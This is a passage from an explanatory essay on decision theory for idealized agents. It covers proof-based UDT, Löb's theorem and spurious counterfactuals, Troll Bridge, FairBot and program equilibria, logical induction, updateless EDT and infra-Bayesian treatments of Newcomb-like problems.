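The argument extends to any list of acts. If PA proved that the agent will not perform some act, it would also prove that this act yields the best payoff, so the agent's search would end at the best payoff. The agent would then return either that act or another act that provably yields the best payoff. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent cannot return the act PA ruled out, and returning the other act would get it the best payoff. The agent therefore always gets the best payoff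 that PA can prove to be attainable. Soares and Fallenstein say that this follows from PA's consistency, but in general it requires the slightly stronger assumption of soundness.

### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

This protection depends on the order of the search. Suppose the agent instead finds a payoff for each act in any order, then picks the act with the highest payoff. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows that such an agent can choose $5 over $10 even when there is no predictor and the agent knows exactly how the choice works.

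The argument uses a theorem of Martin Löb's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates to 1953. The theorem is that PA proves a statement of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ" only if it also proves φ. For example, if φ is "0 = 1", the statement is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) explains that both theorems hold for any theory whose notion of provability meets three standard conditions, so moving to stronger axioms doesn't avoid them.

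Now suppose that when the agent evaluates taking the $10, it first looks for a proof that this yields $0, and that PA can prove this fact about the search. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Taking the $5 yields $5, and the agent will find a proof of this.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
3. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take the $10, and so that taking the $10 yields $0.
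4. The agent finds this proof first, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5.
5. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does so. The agent rejects the $10 because PA proves "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". This conditional is true, in the weak sense of "if", because the agent never takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen calls such conditionals spurious counterfactuals.

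Step 4 requires that PA can prove the order in which the agent searches. Otherwise, PA could not prove from the existence of the spurious proof that the agent will find it before the honest one.

The problem can arise by accident. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a separate program supplies the agent with proofs, and the agent acts on any valid proof that some act is best. The supplier searches for a proof that act 1 yields $5 and that anything else yields at most $5. If it finds one, the agent performs act 1, which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The alternative would actually yield $10. If we make the $10 harder to calculate, the proof that the alternative is best gets longer, but the spurious proof doesn't. A supplier that tried short proofs first could then find the spurious one, even if nobody designed the supplier to mislead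 the agent.

### Doing whatever one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe", that blocks spurious proofs. Before the agent compares any payoffs, it checks whether it can prove from its axioms that it will not perform some act. If it can, it performs that act immediately.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) applies the rule to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's own code. PA proves from the environment's code alone that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing yields $42. One-boxing can't yield both amounts, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, it therefore can't prove any payoffs except $1,000,000 and $1,000,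 and the agent compares these and takes one box. By the same argument, it cooperates with its twin.

The rule works by keeping the agent's choice unprovable in PA. The agent is still deterministic, but in Slepnev's words its "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach". Each act is consistent with PA, even though only one is consistent with all the truths of arithmetic.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, the only order guaranteed to find the best act starts, for every act, with a payoff at least as high as any that is possible. This order has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because any act that PA had ruled out would immediately look as good as possible. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that first tries $5 for one act and $0 for the other takes the $5, while an agent that first tries $10 for both takes the $10.

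Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with this solution, because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. An agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. A simpler way to avoid spurious proofs is to ask what *other* programs would have received in the agent's place. But as with the distant twins, this would leave the agent's copies unchanged, and Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can recognize and reason about their copies.

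### What modal UDT can guarantee

Modal UDT does the best-first search in provability logic, which has a symbol for "PA proves that". An algorithm can determine whether any given statement in this logic is true, so researchers can calculate what the agent would do in a problem written in the logic, even though the agent's search depends on knowing which proofs exist.

The main result covers provably extensional problems, those for which provability logic can prove that the payoff depends only on which act the agent performs, not on the program that produced it. For every such problem, there is a true statement that, when added to PA as an axiom, lets modal UDT get the best payoff available to any agent.

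*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens this by showing that modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory that can be written in provability logic, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and prove which act the rival chooses and what payoff it gets. Suppose the rival defects and gets 1. Since the problem is extensional, the axioms also prove that defecting yields 1 for modal UDT. Its search will then stop at defecting unless it has already found an act that provably yields at least as much. Because the axioms are true, the agent will receive the payoff it has proved.

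Any sufficiently strong axiom from a standard series of consistency axioms will work, so the added axiom doesn't have to be tailored to each problem. The series starts with "PA is consistent" and "PA does not prove that it is inconsistent", and continues in the same way.

But no single version of modal UDT is best on every problem, because how strong its axioms need to be depends on the problem. For any decision theory in this framework, someone can design a problem that gives a lower payoff for whichever act the theory would choose than for any other act. Such a problem can still be provably extensional. Modal UDT with stronger axioms can prove what the weaker version would do and choose something else, but someone can then design a new problem of the same kind for the stronger version.

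### Agents that out-reason their predictors

All these agents have to know when a proof does not exist. An ordinary program could search forever without finding out, so the agents need a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice rather than design a practical algorithm. Limiting the length of the proofs removes the need for an oracle, but Slepnev objects that any limit is an arbitrary number that the problem doesn't supply. The method is also hard to apply when chance is involved, because if a predictor errs at random 1% of the time, neither act provably leads to a particular payoff.

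More reasoning power can also leave an agent with less money. Gary Drescher raised this problem by imagining a predictor that understands the agent's decision theory in general terms, and an agent powerful enough to simulate the predictor in full detail. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions, using Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound.

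In the version that goes well, the predictor searches all proofs in PA and fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large maximum length, starting with the best payoff. This search is finite, so PA can prove its result. There is therefore a short ZFC proof of the statement that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. It follows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box and gets the money.

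The other version swaps the two methods. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to a maximum length, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. PA can trace the predictor's finite search, so the agent can prove what is in the box:

- If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.
- If the box is empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and finds no act that yields more, so the agent takes both.

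The predictor can prove that the agent takes both boxes either way, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, although the payoffs depend on its act in the same way in each version.

An agent that has proved the box is empty treats the contents as fixed, much as a CDT agent does. One commenter suggested that this might be reasonable, since PA can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and an agent that relies on PA may have no reason to trust the predictor. But the commenter still worried that PA proves one-boxing would yield nothing, and doesn't prove that it would yield $1,000,000.

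The same weakness affects bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number it wrote. Otherwise both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, and if it works out that the human will write 9, its best reply is 1. A human who knows this can write 9 without simulating anything.

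### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. The agent tries to prove the payoff of each act in PA and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. If it can't prove that crossing is better, it wades.

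PA can reason about this agent as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given its code, the agent crosses only if PA has also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an act that the agent performs, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing yields −10.

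By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent wades and gets 0. Since PA is consistent, a program that crossed without looking for proofs first would get 10.

The problem is consistent and gives each act exactly one payoff, but the agent misjudges the act it doesn't perform. It has a proof that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Refusing to cross could be defended as caution if the agent were merely unsure about the bridge, since it can't prove that PA is consistent.

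A commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, arguing that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which requires proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski replied with a comparison to chess. A player can't judge a move by assuming that only a mad player would make it and that the rest of the game would therefore go badly. The player has to work out the move's consequences first, because otherwise it might look mad only because the player avoids it. Demski also compared the agent to an EDT agent that refuses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since both treat an act as a symptom of an internal fault.

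Stronger axioms help only if the troll checks a weaker set. An agent that adds "PA is consistent" to its axioms can prove that the bridge is safe when the troll checks only PA's consistency, as modal UDT's optimality result would lead us to expect. But if the troll checks the consistency of the enlarged set of axioms, the same argument again keeps the agent from crossing.

Using probabilities makes the mistake worse. Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility but crosses immediately if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, which is a version of Nesov's rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. It would refuse to cross even if crossing safely had a payoff of 10 and an explosion had a payoff of only −0.000001, because it never weighs the chance of an explosion against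 the chance of a safe crossing.

Occasionally crossing at random doesn't help either, since the troll can punish random crossings too. An agent that learned by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, might cross safely many times and then stop crossing once it finds the proof.

Demski calls the result a catch-22, because agents are exposed to spurious proofs without Nesov's rule and fall for the troll if they use it. Eisenstat's example is also a problem for the more general proposal to trust whichever conditional has the shorter proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a compact version in which act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 always pays 5. The agent performs act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 pays 10. PA instead proves that act 1 pays 0, so the agent takes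 act 2 and gets 5.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says that an "easy" way to pass the test is to use a decision theory based on real counterfactuals, physical or logical. An agent that asks what crossing would bring about can hold the state of its logic fixed, whereas one that only adds "I cross" to what it knows will infer that something is wrong with its logic. But the purpose of searching for proofs was to avoid having to define logical counterfactuals.

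### Twins that read each other's code

Game theorists have another way to make the twin problem precise, without supposing that a program returns something it doesn't. Two players each submit a program that reads the other program's source code and then returns an act in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

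The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But an extra space in one program's code makes both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use provability logic to build programs that can cooperate without matching exactly. One simple example, FairBot, cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it may seem that each would wait for the other to commit. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the proof. Let φ be the statement that FairBot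 cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves φ, then FairBot cooperates, so φ is true. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

The reasoning has the same form as the argument that made an agent take $5 instead of $10. In both cases, a proof of what the program will do leads the program to do it. FairBot benefits because the self-fulfilling proof is about cooperation.

If PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, and these get 2. It defects against all others, which get at most 1. FairBot is therefore a best response to itself, and two FairBots are in program equilibrium. But FairBot is not always the best program to submit. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting.

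FairBot also needs an oracle, because it has to defect when there is *no* proof. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* removes this requirement by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search only up to a large enough limit still cooperate, so ordinary programs can cooperate this way. Román's *Löb's theorem* (2025) describes Critch's paper as a way to encode cooperation between agents.

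Caspar Oesterheld replaced proofs with simulation. Two programs that simply simulated each other would never halt. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes his program, εGroundedFairBot, which avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one run cooperates immediately and the others copy it, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 100 runs on average.

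An opponent can gain a little from the outright cooperation, but not enough to make defecting worthwhile. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q, independently each time it runs. Its expected payoff against εGroundedFairBot works out as

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε) × q.

If ε is less than one half, the opponent does best by always cooperating (q = 1), which gets it 2. An opponent that always defects gets only 1.02 when ε is 1%. The method is harder to extend to three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. This is nearly two when ε is small, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

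*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models on these games and emphasizes that reading an opponent's code makes commitments credible in a way that ordinary games don't allow. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes the result that every equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and always plays the same act. Two programs that always defect are therefore also in equilibrium, which limits what program equilibrium can explain.

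None of these cooperative programs needs logical counterfactuals. CliqueBot compares two pieces of text, FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent, and εGroundedFairBot runs its opponent and copies the result. None of them calculates what it would have gained by returning something else. The players who submit the programs do compare alternatives, but only by supposing that they had submitted different code, which they could have done. The opponent's program would then have read that code and responded to it. Even a CDT player who expects to face FairBot will submit FairBot, since this causes the opponent to cooperate.

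Proof-based UDT is different because the agent compares its own candidate outputs, all but one of which are impossible. The twins in the original dilemma also have to make this comparison, since they are already running when the question arises and can't submit new code. The same difficulty can arise for players who choose programs. If two identical CDT players each expect the other to submit a program that always defects, neither gains by submitting FairBot, and they may both end up with 1. To see that they would both do better with FairBot, each would have to suppose that the two submissions change together.

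## Can uncertainty about one's own choice replace logical counterfactuals?

An agent running a program that hasn't finished calculating doesn't yet know which of its candidate outputs is possible. If it gives each output nonzero probability, it can compare them by ordinary conditioning, without supposing anything it knows to be false.

In the twin problem, let c be the probability that a twin assigns to the shared program returning "cooperate". The twin knows that the programs are identical, so it assigns probability c to both players cooperating, 1 − c to both defecting, and zero to the two mixed outcomes. Its expected payoff is 2c ÷ c = 2 given cooperation and (1 − c) ÷ (1 − c) = 1 given defection. The twin therefore cooperates for any c strictly between 0 and 1.

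*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) separates an agent into a part that holds beliefs and a part that makes decisions. If the belief part has perfect knowledge of the decision part, Bayesian reasoning about other choices becomes "nonsensical", so the belief part must be uncertain about the decision part's algorithm and inputs. In a generalized Newcomb problem, the best choice then depends heavily on how much more the agent thinks the predictor knows about the agent's decision system than the agent does.

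### A market in unproved statements

The standard laws of probability rule out uncertainty about one's own output. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. This is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to the agent's own output, A(x).

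Their alternative, logical induction, treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements, while programs called traders buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

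It follows that each price converges, because otherwise a trader could make unlimited profits by buying whenever it dipped and selling whenever it rose. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability. If there is no quick way to predict remote digits of π, the inductor eventually assigns each one about a 10% chance of being 7. A statement's price converges to 0 only if the axioms refute the statement, and to 1 only if they prove it.

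The last guarantee does not cover the agent's alternatives. If A halts on input x, the axioms refute every output but one, so the probabilities of the others fall towards zero. This can happen before the agent acts, because a logical inductor learns to predict the theorem prover's results. The longer account, *Logical Induction* (2016), leaves open how well inductors answer questions about counterpossibles.

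### When an act's probability approaches zero

Conditional probabilities become unreliable well before the agent is certain of its choice. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. It gives a probability of 0.0001 to taking the $10, and 0.00009 to taking the $10 and receiving nothing. Dividing the second by the first, it concludes that taking the $10 has a 90% chance of yielding nothing. It therefore values the $10 at only $1 and takes the $5. The ratio is badly wrong, but traders could gain at most a hundredth of a cent per share by correcting the prices, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and so both statements are false.

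Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that choosing by an inductor's expected utilities fails because of such counterfactual claims. The mistake can last forever because a wealthy trader can bet that taking the $10 would yield nothing, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the $5. The agent always takes the $5, so the trader never loses money and can repeat the bet the next day.

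Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that uncertainty can make counterfactuals well defined without making them reasonable. Conditioning under logical uncertainty therefore meets the third test of well-posedness, which requires a definite value for the acts not taken, only while the agent is unsure of its choice. Even then, the value comes from the agent's beliefs and may be wrong. Consistency and determinacy still depend on the problem's description.

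### Exploring on purpose

An agent can keep every act's probability above zero by occasionally doing something it would otherwise avoid. It might perform any act whose probability has fallen below a small number ε, much as Nesov's rule makes an agent do what it has proved it will not do. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent then learns what the $10 yields and takes it nearly every time. But this exploration can be disastrous if an act is very harmful.

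As *Embedded Agency* explains, exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. In Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor can predict this also matters. Suppose the agent departs from its usual act in a random 1% of games, and the predictor is perfect except that it may be unable to foresee these departures.

| Case | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Predictor's accuracy |
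|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresees exploration | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 100% |
| It doesn't, and the agent usually takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 99% |
| It doesn't, and the agent usually takes both | $0 | $1,000 | 99% |

If the predictor foresees exploration, the agent learns to take one box. Otherwise, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more in the agent's experience, so it learns to take both and usually finds the opaque box empty. The same happens when the predictor has exactly the agent's information, because it can't foresee exploration that the agent can't foresee.

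Exploration can also make twins act differently. If each explores independently 1% of the time, they act alike in only 98.02% of games. A twin that defects while exploring usually meets a cooperator and receives 3, so both twins learn to defect. If they use the same sequence of pseudorandom numbers, they explore together and learn that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Exploration therefore gives each act a value based on experience, but a predictor can be perfect only if it can foresee the exploration.

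### Learning without counterfactual payoffs

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Only the option it takes has a reward, and their theory does not address what reward another option would have brought. Before each decision, the agent estimates the reward it will receive. It also considers hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward.

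A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in these tests grows without limit.

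An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. A small allowance, which shrinks over time, lets them bid again occasionally.

This approach can handle a problem that makes ordinary rational choice contradictory. An agent can take either 50 cents or an option that pays $1 if the agent's program takes the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew all logical truths would know which option it was going to take, but the other option would then pay more, so it could never choose the better one.

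One hypothesis recommends taking the 50 cents and promises a reward of 50 cents. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 50 cents, and its average reward must match this. The other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the 50 cents almost every time, without having to determine whether the other option would have paid $1.

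By the same argument, these agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The argument requires one-boxing to pay $1,000,000 reliably, even when the agent is only testing a hypothesis. A predictor can foresee these tests if it runs the agent's program, because the theory doesn't require the agent to randomize, but not if it knows only the agent's usual choice.

Exact twins that play repeatedly and always see the same things learn to cooperate, because the prediction "cooperate and expect 2" is correct every time. For two different agents of this kind, the theory allows many outcomes. They can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than 1 on average, the amount each can guarantee by defecting. For example, they might always cooperate, or they might both cooperate in only 1% of games and both defect in the rest. Standard regret-minimizing learners, which compare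 each reward with the reward another act would have given, always end up defecting.

The theory drops the third test, because under it acts not taken have no payoff. The description must still be consistent, and where an act reliably guarantees a reward, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. The theory does not specify how much more it might earn. These requirements apply only in the limit, so an agent can satisfy them and still choose badly in its first million games, and they do not determine what an agent should do in a single meeting with a predictor.

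### Conditioning on the policy

A less radical repair is updateless EDT, the policy-based version of EDT that MacDermott and colleagues suggest as a substitute for FDT. It ignores what the agent has observed and picks the policy π with the highest E[V | policy = π].

Counterfactual mugging, one of the cases in Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, shows the difference. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

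For ordinary EDT, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. Updateless EDT compares the two policies:

- pay after heads: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- refuse after heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

The agent therefore pays, as it would under FDT. MacDermott and colleagues stress that choosing a policy is not enough if the agent still conditions on what it sees. Given heads, a policy of paying is worth −$100, the same as the act of paying.

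Critics can object that a policy may be a symptom of something it doesn't influence. An updateless EDT agent takes one box against a predictor that only reads a gene, and doesn't smoke in versions of the smoking lesion where the lesion affects people's policies. An agent that conditions on its algorithm's output does the same. MacDermott and colleagues report doubts about whether such problems are well defined. Those doubts are reasonable if everyone follows updateless EDT, because everyone then has the same policy, which can't correlate with the gene or lesion. But the correlation can persist if only some people follow updateless EDT, and a predictor that reads a gene is easier to imagine than one that simulates a mind.

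Conditioning on a policy also requires the agent to be unsure which policy it has. Soares and Fallenstein warn that evaluating policies this way "threatens to bring back" EDT's difficulties with events of zero probability. Logical uncertainty could supply the missing probabilities, but it is hard to combine with ignoring observations. Suppose the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin. To ignore the digit, the agent has to return to the beliefs it had before it calculated the digit, but a logical inductor has no fixed starting beliefs. If the agent discards too many of its calculations, it may also lose the proof that its twin always acts as it does.

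If the prediction depends on the policy, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, the description passes the tests of consistency and determinacy. Updateless EDT passes the third test only for policies that the agent assigns a positive probability.

### No fact of the matter, or a different program

Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, has described two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. One is non-realism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only the acts the agent performs and the observations it makes. Before choosing, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what each act would guarantee, as proof-based UDT does.

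A twin that is still deliberating can reason that cooperation yields 2 and defection yields 1, and so cooperate. But suppose two twins have defected, and an observer who has run their program asks whether they chose badly. The observer knows that they could not have cooperated, so every statement of the form "if they cooperated, they received..." is vacuously true. Taylor sees this dependence on what the evaluator knows as a problem, because it makes it hard for agents with different information to evaluate each other's choices. Spurious proofs also remain a danger. Non-realists do not dispute the first two tests but reject the third, since in their view an act has a value for the agent only while the agent is deliberating.

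In Taylor's second approach, the agent's source code depends on its policy. Suppose a robot reads its own code, A, and performs act X. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had read the same code and performed Y. Taylor answers that it would not have read the same code. Only a different program, B, performs Y in that situation, so the programmers would have written B and the robot would have read B. This history is consistent, but it differs from the actual one before the robot's choice.

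For twins with a common programmer, "if I had cooperated" now means that the programmer installed a cooperative program in both, in which case each twin would have received 2. Like Schwarz's similar proposal, this approach does not extend to twins with separate origins. It does block spurious proofs, because a proof that program A defects gives no information about what a twin running program B would receive.

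However, the most plausible world where the agent runs a different program may be a poor guide to the actual world. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. A program that goes right despite this experience would be strange, and might exist mainly in strange worlds. If the agent thinks going right pays $5 in 90% of those worlds and $100 in the other 10%, it values going right at $14.50 and wrongly goes right. Taylor replies that it is stranger still to imagine a program that maximizes its payoff and yet goes right. That is a fair criticism of logical counterfactuals, but the $100 is still irrelevant to the agent's choice.

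Policy-dependent source code therefore makes each alternative consistent. But it meets the third test only if we add a rule for choosing the alternative program and the history behind it. The usual descriptions of these problems don't provide such a rule.

### Forgetting what the agent will do

Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) also requires consistent alternatives but obtains them by removing information. If a description allows only one act, the question of what the agent should do has a trivial answer. To make the question non-trivial, we erase some of what we know about the agent until several worlds are consistent with what is left, then compare the payoffs in those worlds.

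Suppose both boxes are transparent, a perfect predictor fills the second box only for agents who would take one box on seeing it full, and the agent sees the million. The agent must then be a one-boxer. Leong erases both the agent's choice and the fact that the box is full. This leaves two worlds, one where the box is full and the agent takes only that box, and one where the box is empty and the agent takes both. The first pays $1,000,000 and the second $1,000, so one-boxing is better. The comparison is now about whoever is there at the end of the game, rather than the agent who sees the million.

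It is still unclear what the predictor should expect a two-boxer to do on seeing a full box, because a two-boxer can never see one. Leong's solution is to let the predictor calculate the agent's response to an *input* that represents a full box, just as a blackmailer can calculate how a refuser would respond to a letter that the blackmailer never sends.

For the twins, we can erase what their program does while keeping the fact that they run the same program. That leaves one world where both cooperate and receive 2, and another where both defect and receive 1. But we could instead erase the fact that the programs are the same and keep the fact that the other twin defects. Cooperating then yields 0 and defecting yields 1, which is CDT's comparison. Both sets of worlds are consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine what to erase.

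Leong accepts that such counterfactuals depend on what the agent knows. In one of his examples, two people will both choose A. The first learns that the other will choose A, and the second learns that their choices will match. Although they are in the same situation, the first should treat the other's choice as fixed, while the second should treat the two choices as linked.

Erasing too much can also cause problems. Suppose one-boxers will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between $0 and $10 million. If we forget everything about how the agent decides, neither one-boxing nor two-boxing has a single payoff. To fix this, Leong proposes comparing policies that cover all the choices.

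Once someone specifies what to erase, the resulting problem can pass all three tests. If no erasure leaves several consistent worlds, Leong concludes that there is no decision problem. But his scheme is informal, and he leaves open how to decide in general what to erase.

### Predictors as sets of environments

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents that may be unable to describe their surroundings exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent can work with a set of possible environments without assigning a probability to each, as an ordinary Bayesian would. It chooses the policy with the best worst case across that set.

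Gelb represents a perfect predictor by including one environment for each policy the predictor might have forecast. If the agent acts against the forecast, that history stops and its probability disappears. The probabilities in an environment can therefore add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss the agent tries to minimize, so a contradiction can never be the worst case.

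In Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000.

| Agent's policy | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. It never needs a value for taking both boxes and finding the million, because no environment contains that outcome. The twin problem works the same way if each environment fixes the other twin's act and stops when the agent acts differently from that twin. The worst-case payoff is then 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

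For a single game, this only excludes the impossible combinations by stipulation, and a conditional calculation excludes the same ones. The theory also shows that if an agent plays repeatedly and has this model among its hypotheses, it must learn to one-box to keep its losses close to the best achievable.

The method fails on the transparent problem in which a perfect predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full. Consider two of the four policies and two of the four possible forecasts:

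| Agent's policy | Forecast: one box only if full | Forecast: always both |
|---|---|---|
| One box only if full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Always both | Contradiction | $1,000 |

If the forecast is "always both", the box is empty. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full then takes both boxes, as forecast. The forecast is wrong about how this agent would respond to a full box, but nothing contradicts it because the agent never sees one. This policy and the policy of always taking both boxes therefore have the same worst case of $1,000, and the agent has no reason to prefer the first, which would really earn $1,000,000. Predicting a response instead of an act had given each policy one outcome, but the infra-Bayesian model loses this benefit because it checks forecasts only against what the agent does.

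Gelb calls the missing condition pseudocausality. A problem fails it if a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism can reply that we shouldn't expect any learner to succeed in problems that fail the condition, since an agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out should abandon the hypothesis. XOR Blackmail and counterfactual mugging satisfy the condition, and infra-Bayesianism recommends refusing in the first and paying in the second.

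A little noise also restores the right answer. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the box 1% of the time for agents who would take both. An agent that one-boxes on seeing the million will eventually see it and contradict the forecast "always both". After 500 games, the environment with that forecast retains less than 1% of its probability. The worst case is then an environment where the forecasts are mostly right, so the best policy is to take only the million when it is there.

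Gelb's definition of a Newcomb-like problem requires each policy to have a definite distribution of outcomes, so any problem that fits it already passes the tests of consistency and determinacy. This requirement is essential because the theory assigns no loss to contradictions. If every forecast had to match the act of an agent looking into transparent boxes, an agent that one-boxed only when the box was empty would contradict every environment and get a perfect score. The theory also meets the third test, since every policy has a definite worst-case value, but in problems without pseudocausality that value can differ from what the policy would earn.

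*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In its Newcomb problem, the boxes hold $1 and $10, and the predictor has accuracy α. One-boxing is worth 10α and two-boxing 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent chose the better policy on each side of this threshold. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and updateless EDT would give the same answers.

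A separate experiment measured how much an infra-Bayesian agent loses by preparing for the worst. The agent chose repeatedly between two options, the better of which might conceal a rare loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds contained this trap, the agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that had wrongly assumed traps were rare. When only 1% of worlds did, the infra-Bayesian agent's shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.
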